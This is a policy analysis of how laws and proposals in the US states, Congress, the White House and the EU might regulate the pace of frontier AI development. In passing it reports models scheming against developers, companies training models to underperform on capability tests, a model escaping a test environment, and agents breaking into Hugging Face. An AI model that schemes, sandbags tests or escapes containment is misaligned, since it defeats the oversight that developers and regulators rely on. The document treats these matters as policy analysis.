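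Few published safety cases would satisfy a demanding regulator. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a Google DeepMind safety case, which claimed that a model could not cause severe harm inside Google by scheming, or secretly working against its developers. The paper judges the case unsound because its writers and outside reviewers had raised objections that remained unresolved. The case claimed that the model was incapable of such harm, but it also assumed that people were overseeing the model. If Google had needed a regulator's approval for internal use, a regulator who agreed with the paper would have had to keep the model out of Google's own systems.

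Other regulators might have accepted the same document. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how to apply standards of acceptable risk consistently across developers as an unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, one regulator could treat a legal text as a formality while another applies the same text as a moratorium. *Certified Safe* (2024) makes a case for approval regulation but warns that significant work is needed before such a regime can be effective.

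### Halting work after a warning sign

Aviation offers a recent example of a safety regulator limiting pace after an accident. In January 2024, after a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX in flight, the FAA (2024) told Boeing that it would not approve any expansion of MAX production until the agency was satisfied that the company had fixed its quality problems. Boeing could keep building planes at its current rate. The agency did not estimate how long the fixes would take, according to Free Malaysia Today's *FAA freezes Boeing MAX output hike but ends partial grounding* (2024). In May 2026 the FAA approved an increase to 47 planes a month, and by July Boeing was studying further increases, Catchpole and Shepardson (2026) report in *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*.

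A similar AI law could halt work after an incident, such as a model escaping from a test environment, or once a model reaches a capability, such as doing an AI researcher's job unsupervised. Deciding when work may restart would be harder. *RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023) separates tests of whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried from tests of whether it would ever try. Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, thought that careful engineers could run the first kind reliably but that nobody yet knew how to run the second. A halt that starts with a test of ability and ends with a test of intentions could therefore last for years. Some commenters on the post also doubted the tests of ability, since users may later find skills that the testers missed.

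A trigger also gives a company a reason not to find that its models meet it. Anthropic raised this problem about its own policy. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, crossing a capability threshold could lead to expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. A company could also train its models to do badly on the test. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks, which tends to reveal hidden ability, and by using AI to search the company's research for signs of cheating.

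### Training, internal use and release

Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, and the law forbids its release until a regulator approves it in July. For six months the company can use the model to write code, run experiments and generate training data for its successor. In July the public gets a model that the company may already have replaced internally.

A rule that restricts only release does not address most of what worries critics of racing. In Gan's model, a rule that only delayed sales during takeoff would not slow developers, because they earn nothing from customers before takeoff ends. A real company would lose revenue and perhaps investors, which could slow it down. But it could also do research with the chips that would have served the new model to customers.

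Models inside a company can also be more dangerous than the versions that customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let them read private code or start training runs. Kwon and Casper describe internal use as "upstream" of release, since a company's internal choices today determine which models the public gets later, and how soon. Even so, one federal bill they examine, from September 2025, would enforce its rules only against released systems. It is still unclear whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal use, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

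Legislators who want to regulate internal use have to decide when a new use begins. A released model usually has a version number and a launch date, but a company can retrain an internal model every week and connect it to other systems without any launch. If each change needed approval, research would nearly stop. If only major changes did, the company would probably decide which ones were major. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests a lighter rule, under which developers would report what their internal models can do, how staff use them, and which safeguards and internal controls apply. Such a report could alert regulators without making the company wait for a reply.

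A rule on training applies earlier still, before there is a model to misuse or steal. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave a reason to regulate this stage in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He argued that if thieves made a model widely available, others could later find ways to make it more dangerous without another large training run. He called a law that restricts releasing language models but not training them an example of "totally mis-aimed regulation". The drawback of regulating training is that the regulator has to rely on forecasts of what the model will be able to do.

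Drug companies have raced for decades to develop new drugs, even though the need for approval delays sales. Among drugs that followed the first of their class to market between 2005 and 2011, 90 percent had begun human trials or applied to start them before US regulators approved the first, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Tufts CSDD says drug companies are in competitive development races to be first to market* (2015). Pharmafile reports that 83 percent had already reached the second phase of trials. In 43 classes that *Competitive Development in Pharmacologic Classes* examined, the median wait for a second approved drug was 2.7 years. Regulators still affected the speed of development, because companies must submit trial plans before testing and results as they go. These figures can't show how fast companies would have gone without the rules. A release rule would probably slow AI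 companies less than drug companies, because an unreleased AI model can help its developer build the next one, which an unapproved drug can't do.

### A limit on estimated risk

The rule the AI Futures Project prefers in principle would cover training and internal use as well as release. The government would cap the existential risk each company may create, and outside assessors would estimate that risk.

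Several assessment organizations would have the same access to each company that its employees have. Each would estimate the danger from the company's work over a coming period, because responding only after an accident would be too late if the first one could be irrecoverable. The government would average the estimates, keeping each assessor's weight the same at every company. A company whose average was over the limit would have to slow down, add safeguards or withdraw models until the average was back within the limit.

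In its example, the group starts from the 18-month takeoff and 75 percent chance of catastrophe that Gan borrowed, and supposes that the rule could lower that chance to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. With three companies, each could then run about a 1 percent risk of catastrophe a month. That is roughly right, since three companies each running a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months create a combined risk of 42 percent.

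But if the rule stretched takeoff to 30 months and every company used its full allowance, the total would reach 60 percent. A monthly limit therefore has to fall as takeoff gets longer, unless the law also limits the total. The group would tighten the limit if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up.

#### Advantages over compute shares

A risk limit takes effect later than a fixed research share, which gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. On Gan's full-speed path, the danger from each company stays below 1 percent a month for about the first 11 months, then climbs to about 40 percent a month at the end. A risk limit would therefore not constrain a company at first, but would force drastic changes near the end.

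Slowing down might not be enough near the end of takeoff. In Gan's model, half of the danger at full speed comes from models already in use, so a company at that stage could stop all training and still be far above the limit. To get below it, the company would have to withdraw its strongest model or find a way to control it, and a cap on the research share requires neither step.

A company could also meet the risk limit by working more safely. It might choose a training method that needs ten times as much compute but produces a model whose reasoning people can read, or pay for close monitoring of its AI agents. The compute-heavy method would only put the company further behind under a compute cap. A risk limit could instead let it advance faster than a careless rival, so companies would still compete, but safety work would help them win.

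Trusted estimates might also help companies slow down together voluntarily. Each could lower its risk a little and see whether the others did the same, although the group warns that one defection could restart the race.

#### Weaknesses

The limit's effect depends on risk estimates that nobody can check against experience. If assessors put the risk at half its true level, companies that seemed to meet the 1 percent limit would create a 66 percent chance of catastrophe over 18 months, close to the 75 percent at full speed. METR already publishes risk reports based on access to companies, but the one the AI Futures Project cites contains no numerical estimates.

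Campos (2023) argues in *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* that nuclear regulators faced a similar problem before they had many accidents to learn from, and that the industry got better at estimating risk by doing it repeatedly. US rules require reactor designs to have a theoretical core-damage frequency of no more than once in 10,000 years. But Campos notes that engineers understand how reactors work and fail much better than anyone understands large AI models.

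The AI Futures Project admits several other weaknesses:

- Few institutions could resist company pressure on the assessors for long, and a badly run version might crowd out rules that are harder to game.
- A limit on near-term risk gives companies little reason to fund alignment research that pays off years later.
- The estimates could miss harm that spreads through competitors. If rivals can steal a strong model or train their own on its answers, it might be better for a company to spend more time with weak models, even if its own monthly risk is low.

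The group would start with simple limits on compute or on the age of research models, because a risk limit needs more preparation and would be hard to run well.

### The 2023 dispute over if-then commitments

Companies had already tried a voluntary version of a conditional halt. In an *if-then commitment*, a company promises to have certain protections in place, or stop, if its models reach a dangerous capability. Anthropic published the first full set in 2023 and called it a responsible scaling policy, or RSP. That autumn, people who considered advanced AI dangerous disagreed about whether such policies amounted to pauses.

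Hubinger, who had helped draft Anthropic's policy, argued that a scaling policy with safety conditions can serve as a pause. On this view, anyone who wants a temporary pause must have a condition for ending it, and should ask companies and governments to adopt that condition. Companies would commit first, and governments would later turn the commitments into law. Near the point where a model might be able to take over, a company would have to understand it well enough to rule out hidden deception, or stop scaling. Even a permanent stop would in practice look like a policy with thresholds that are "essentially impossible to meet".

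Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked on responsible scaling policies, thought that very good ones could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. But in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he argued that voluntary promises could not replace regulation. He thought governments should already require protections that take a long time to build, such as much better security, before companies train larger models, and that such requirements would often lead to temporary pauses.

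Karnofsky, who disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president, would have preferred a worldwide pause if everyone had agreed on the danger. Since they didn't, a conditional pause had an advantage because people who thought the danger distant or small could also support it.

Critics answered that the conditions were too vague to stop anyone. Campos said the policies listed warning signs without stating how much risk was acceptable, so nobody could tell whether a company that passed its own tests was safe. Campos also objected to an optional clause that let a company continue if less careful rivals were racing ahead, arguing that every company thinks of itself as the careful one. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) called voluntary commitments inadequate and asked for a global cap on compute instead. Their organization, Control AI, campaigned against the policies before that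 year's AI Safety Summit in Britain. In *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, it takes credit for keeping an endorsement of scaling out of the summit's joint statement.

One commenter on Hubinger's post, defending the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause, argued that a halt should end only after someone had shown that the risk was gone, and that nobody should assume this would happen. Hubinger's plan also allowed for a long halt, but treated solving the problem as the expected way to end it.

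The voluntary policies did not turn into pauses. The first version of Anthropic's policy said that danger from other companies' models would not excuse danger from its own, but the second allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold. Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026, arguing mainly that it would fall behind if it alone slowed down. Early in 2025, another commenter concluded that the claim in Hubinger's title was wrong for voluntary policies but might be roughly right for policies that governments enforce. Hubinger replied that the plan had included government enforcement from the start.

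## Why have the laws passed so far chosen safety minimums and disclosure?

Legislators turned parts of companies' voluntary policies into law while the companies were rewriting them. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make the largest frontier developers publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union requires developers to test their most capable models and reduce the risks they find. None of these laws limits how fast a company may advance, and only the European one lets officials take a dangerous model off the market.

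### California's template

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first state law specifically on frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), such a developer must:

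- publish a framework that describes how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces risks, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risk from internal use, and then comply with that framework
- publish a report on each new model, with a summary of its risk assessments, no later than the model's release
- send the state's emergency office a confidential summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months
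- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger

California's legislature left the content of the framework to each company. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls the bill "very light-touch" and notes that it "does not prescribe any particular standards". The company decides which capabilities are dangerous, which safeguards are enough, and whether to release the model.

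The duty to comply goes further than disclosure. If a company's framework promises to stop training when a model reaches some capability, continuing becomes illegal, so the law works like a conditional halt for that company. But the company can rewrite its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that weakened its policy as Anthropic did in February 2026 would only have to explain the change publicly. Since the state can enforce only what a company has written down, a vague framework carries less legal risk than a precise one.

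The law defines incidents narrowly. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if someone dies or is hurt. Suppose a model breaks out of a test environment and into another company's systems without injuring anyone. The developer has to report this only if the break-in causes catastrophic harm (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage) or if the model deceived the developer in a way that made such a catastrophe materially more likely.

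### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended in March 2026, copies most of California's definitions and duties. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, developers must report an incident within 72 hours and pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services that administers the law. The act also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, but nothing about how dangerous its models are, so the requirement resembles a license only in form. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the department could ask for more, because the amended act gives it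 broad power to write rules.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The act uses "the same core regulatory template", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but it also requires large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. No other state had required this (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). They cover compliance, so auditors don't have to assess the quality of the framework itself.

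The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, instead names results that developers must pursue. Its strictest duties for general-purpose AI apply to models with *systemic risk*, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and lets the European Commission designate other models. Based on Epoch AI's estimate, a model the size of GPT-4o would fall under the European rules but not the American ones.

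Article 55 of the act requires developers to test these models, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. The act does not define how much risk is acceptable. Under a 2025 code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply, signatories should continue developing or selling a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable by criteria they write themselves.

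Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a company that refuses. Because this power concerns whether a model is available on the market, it resembles a release rule more than a limit on pace.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Models above 10²⁵ operations, and others the Commission designates |
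| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework; report on new models, internal use and incidents | Same, plus a disclosure statement renewed at least every two years | Same core, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, secure the models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
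| Power to stop a model | None | None based on its danger | Civil penalties only | Commission can ask for restriction, withdrawal or recall |

The American penalties are tiny compared with the sums at stake. California's maximum fine is less than OpenAI spent on research and development compute in an average two hours of 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. The EU could fine a company with €20 billion in annual turnover €600 million, which is enough to matter to the company but might not outweigh the commercial gain from being first. The state laws therefore depend heavily on reputation and on how investors, customers and courts use the published documents.

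### The release bans that governors rejected

California's legislature had already passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, and to write a safety protocol before training began. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation.

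Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued in his veto message that the bill "could give the public a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, he argued, and the bill ignored whether a company used its model in a risky setting. He refused to settle for a solution that was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also wrote that any effective framework needs to "keep pace with the technology itself", as quoted in *SB 53*, an earlier analysis by the same Assembly committee.

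The governor then convened a working group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis of SB 53. Newsom signed that bill exactly a year after the veto, even though it also covers only very large models, regardless of how companies use them, and keeps the 10²⁶ threshold. The two bills differed mainly in what they required of companies above the threshold, which suggests that the strictness of SB 1047 mattered more to the veto than its criteria for which models to cover.

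In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to changes. In the accompanying memorandum, as quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendment that followed replaced the act's whole text with a version close to California's law, without the ban.

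Hochul's complaint about specificity concerned the bill in general, so it doesn't prove that the ban was the main problem, but it fits the ban well. A developer that had found some dangerous capabilities and added some safeguards would have had to guess whether a court would later call the remaining risk unreasonable. Supporters of the ban could answer that American product safety law has used the phrase "unreasonable risk" for decades, though regulators of products such as lawnmowers and toys have accident records to consult.

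Neither of these bans was a limit on pace. The governors were choosing between a strong safety floor and a weak one.

### What Washington did in 2026

Federal officials moved later and asked for less. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order sets up a classified test of how well AI models can hack, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that this part does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

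An earlier draft of the order had allowed a 90-day window. The White House postponed a May 21 signing ceremony over concerns that the order could hurt American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Politico called the shorter window "the AI industry's latest victory", according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The administration was divided. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* relays Politico's report, from anonymous officials, that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models such as Claude Mythos, which foreign adversaries might turn into weapons. David Sacks favored a pro-innovation approach. A third group, which included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, favored the voluntary first look.

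Outsiders can't easily judge what the review achieves because the White House has no plans to publish its framework, Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Some critics also doubt that the review is voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that every other developer will take the administration's use of export controls against Anthropic as a threat. If that is right, Washington can already hold back a model without any safety law, using powers that have no published safety standard.

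The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee. The controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep models from hacking into systems. The internal team's work includes checking that staff fix any problems. The board committee must be independent and receives reports from the other three layers.

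The accord goes further than the state laws in one respect, because it covers models that hack other systems even if nobody gets hurt. But it is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding", and no part of it concerns the pace of AI development.

A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the follow-up. It adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first meeting commissioned a study of AI risks and discussed no new laws or rules. The group is also building a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and similar problems. Its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" but did not name a penalty.

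On December 3 the task force and the six signatories agreed that each company would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by the end of the year. Each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim to" hold a first meeting of the board committee by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

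*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that these remain pledges and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The parties also haven't fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls should monitor, according to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese report that draws on Semafor. An auditor hired in December may therefore have little to audit against until the companies write their own standards in January.

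### Did regulators simply lack information?

Legislators said they needed better information from companies. SB 53's findings state that existing company reports are not "consistent and sufficient", that mandatory reporting would give officials "timely and accurate information", and that incident reports would let the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerged. New York's legislature adopted nearly the same language. A government that doesn't know what companies are building has good reason to ask them before it sets standards, and Newsom had called for evidence first when he vetoed SB 1047.

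A shortage of information can explain why California wanted disclosure in SB 53, but not why it settled for so little. After the Assembly committee approved an earlier version by 10 votes to 0, the bill's supporters weakened it "to address opposition concerns". They dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, removed assessments of internal use from public view, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Each change gave regulators or the public less information.

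If disclosure were a first step, the laws would probably also prepare for a second. New York's law does to some extent, because its new office must recommend updates to the law every year from 2028. California requires annual recommendations too, but only about which models and companies its law should cover.

### How much did industry shape the result?

The committee's analysis is the most direct evidence on this question. The amendments reduced disclosure, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. New York's final law also dropped audits and lowered fines from the original proposal, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

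Disclosure also required little change from the leading companies, because they were already publishing safety frameworks. Both legislatures said so in their findings, and presented the laws partly as a way to bring other companies up to that practice, which is how a safety floor is supposed to help careful companies.

Industry was divided over SB 53. Anthropic supported it, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it. Three other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it further. The committee warned that some of these positions might predate the latest changes to the bill.

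Opposition to audits was not a permanent barrier, since Illinois made them compulsory within a year of California's removing them, through a bill with broadly bipartisan sponsorship. The Illinois legislature finished work on the bill by May 29, 2026, so OpenAI's disclosure of its escaped agents that July can't have been the cause. Anthropic's announcement about Claude Mythos in April came early enough to have influenced the bill, but the official summary, LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), doesn't connect the two.

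### Fear of losing the race

Competition with other countries explains the federal choices better than the state ones. Executive Order 14409 rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and refers to "global AI dominance", and worries about competitiveness delayed its signing. On the day of the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

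SB 53's findings open with the claim that California is "leading the world" in AI and call for balancing the technology's benefits and risks. They never mention China or any other rival. The governor's office announced the law under the headline *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Newsom was clearly thinking about protecting a local industry. It is less clear whether anyone expected companies to move to another state, and moving would not have helped them much. New York's act, for instance, covers any frontier model that operates in the state, wherever the company trained it.

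The states' laws became more alike. Hochul and legislative leaders used California's law as the framework for New York's, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, and Illinois drew on both laws. Matching laws spare companies the cost of following several sets of rules, but each new state also starts with a text from which lawmakers have already removed the strictest parts.

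### Could a state have done more?

Officials often describe the state laws as substitutes for a federal one. Newsom's signing statement mentioned "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", and Illinois Governor JB Pritzker said "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", according to the Daily Herald.

States also face legal limits. Under the *dormant Commerce Clause*, which courts derive from the US Constitution, a state may not excessively burden trade between states. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in AI companies, argued that the California and New York proposals risked violating this doctrine. A limit on pace would be more vulnerable to this objection than a disclosure duty, since it would hold back a company's products in all 50 states. New York confined its law to models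 developed or operated in the state, which MultiState thinks may help it survive a legal challenge.

The president has also put pressure on states, through a December 2025 order that threatened to withhold federal money from those whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* credits the order with narrowing or rolling back laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but not with stopping the three frontier laws. Hochul agreed to the weaker RAISE Act also in December 2025. The timing suggests the order may have influenced her, but the memorandum's stated objection was about specificity.

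These limits probably kept state legislators cautious. They can't be the main explanation, because Newsom wrote in his veto message that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", and because the federal government, which has far more power over a national industry, chose voluntary measures. The EU could act across a market of 27 countries and gave itself the power to remove models, but it set no limit on pace.

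### The missing measure, and the missing proposal

A lack of agreed measures might also explain the choice. It would help explain what happened to the release bans, since nobody had settled how much risk was unreasonable or how to estimate it. It explains the absence of a compute cap much less well, because all three states already use a number of operations to decide which models they cover, and a cap could have used the same kind of number. Newsom objected in 2024 that size is a poor guide to danger, and that objection would also apply to a cap. But the state documents don't discuss a cap, so there is no sign that legislators considered one and gave up for lack of a measure.

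The simplest explanation is that limits on pace were not yet a serious option when the states wrote their laws. The template dates from 2025, when calls to slow down came mostly from outside the industry. The Illinois legislature sent its bill to the governor within days of June 4, 2026, when Anthropic called for a global mechanism to pause development. By September the lead sponsors of all three state laws were asking companies for a pacing framework.

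That explanation does not fit the White House, which chose controls and audits even though it knew that slowing down was an alternative. By the time of the accord, employees of leading developers had asked Washington to support ways of slowing down, and Dario Amodei, who signed the accord, had argued for it too.

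## Which pending measures would reach the pace of development?

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed much stricter rules than the states or the White House had adopted. One draft, the SAFE AI Act, would give federal officials power over how fast frontier developers advance. Most of the others would control when a company may sell a model but let the company use it for research while waiting to sell it.

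Congress has not enacted any of the pending measures. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that this Congress hasn't passed when it ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse. Sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control, and President Trump could still veto it.

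The table lists the proposals roughly from lightest to strictest, with two indirect limits in the last rows. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

| Measure | Does it bind before release? | Does it bind internal research? | Who decides when it ends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | No | No, officials would only track it | – |
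| AI Kill Switch Act | No | No | Department of Homeland Security |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, officials could block a dangerous model | In an emergency, under the July text | Commerce Secretary, who must keep renewing an order |
| MONITOR Act | Yes, through a license | Not through the license | The regulator that grants the license |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes, through tests and federal standards | Yes, including its speed | CAISI, or the Commerce Secretary for emergency halts |
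| Human Control Over AI Act | Yes, through licenses to train and deploy | Yes, by banning self-improvement | A new agency |
| Sanders's superintelligence ban | Yes | Only at the point of superintelligence | Nobody, unless Congress repeals it |
| Data-center moratorium | Indirectly | Indirectly | The legislature that passed it |
| Chip export controls | Only for rivals | Only for rivals | The US government |

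### Tests, audits and licenses

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can develop their successors on their own. Rep. Whitesides's office says the bill responds to "Pacing the Frontier", the July letter from employees of leading AI companies. It is the least strict of the proposals, but it covers internal research, which several stricter ones do not.

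*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more ambitious bills: SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23 as a narrower version of their June discussion draft, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verification organization to assess whether they have reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines the risk as acceptable when a model's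 expected benefits outweigh it.

Suppose a model is expected to bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the model passes. A stronger model with twice the benefits could pass with twice the risk. Assessors would judge one model at a time, so how fast companies produced new ones would not affect the result.

The bill gives auditors a reason to be strict. Under the July text, a verification organization could lose its license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the company had ignored it. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, argues in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that without such an incentive, auditors paid by AI companies will compete to cause their customers the least trouble. Officials could raise the bill's threshold of 10²⁶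 operations but not lower it, so models trained with more efficient methods could fall below it and escape the law.

Trahan published an outline of a revised version on November 19. It would let states keep stricter laws, whereas the July text would have barred them from adding obligations in three areas. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Officials could block a model without first telling companies what counts as safe.

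Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service lists as introduced on December 3, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Like any rule that covers only release, it would still let the company use an unapproved model to build the next one.

A license would partly formalize what the federal government already does. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, an Anthropic model. Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. Bullock calls the episode "a de facto licensing regime" that gave the company no due process. In *Responsible Innovation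 at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation writes that the administration regularly prevents releases based on unspecified criteria.

In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating another release rule. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would require companies to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block unsafe models, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. As of mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who would test the models.

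### Emergency halts

Two of the July bills contain a conditional halt. Section 8 of the original FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, using the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's law. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The halt would therefore end unless officials showed that the danger persisted, whereas a safety-case rule would keep the company stopped until it proved safety.

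The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day, is in the House Homeland Security Committee. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a covered system must have cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and a company offering it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it the year before. After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or a shutdown. The slowdown would apply to the system in use, not to research on its successor.

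A company that defies an emergency order under the bill could be fined $20 million a day. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI spent about $14 million a day on research and development compute in 2024, so the fine is far more serious than those in the state laws. But the bill would probably not have covered the incident that prompted it, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that included an unreleased model. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others.

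Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before it adjourns. In January he becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus, which should help him if he has to reintroduce it.

### The SAFE AI Act's power over pace

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican of the three, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2. They have not yet introduced it as a bill.

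Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test each model before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

Another provision would let CAISI require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to frontier development. Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the first bill to directly address pacing. They describe the power as discretionary, so CAISI could act without waiting for an accident or choose not to act at all.

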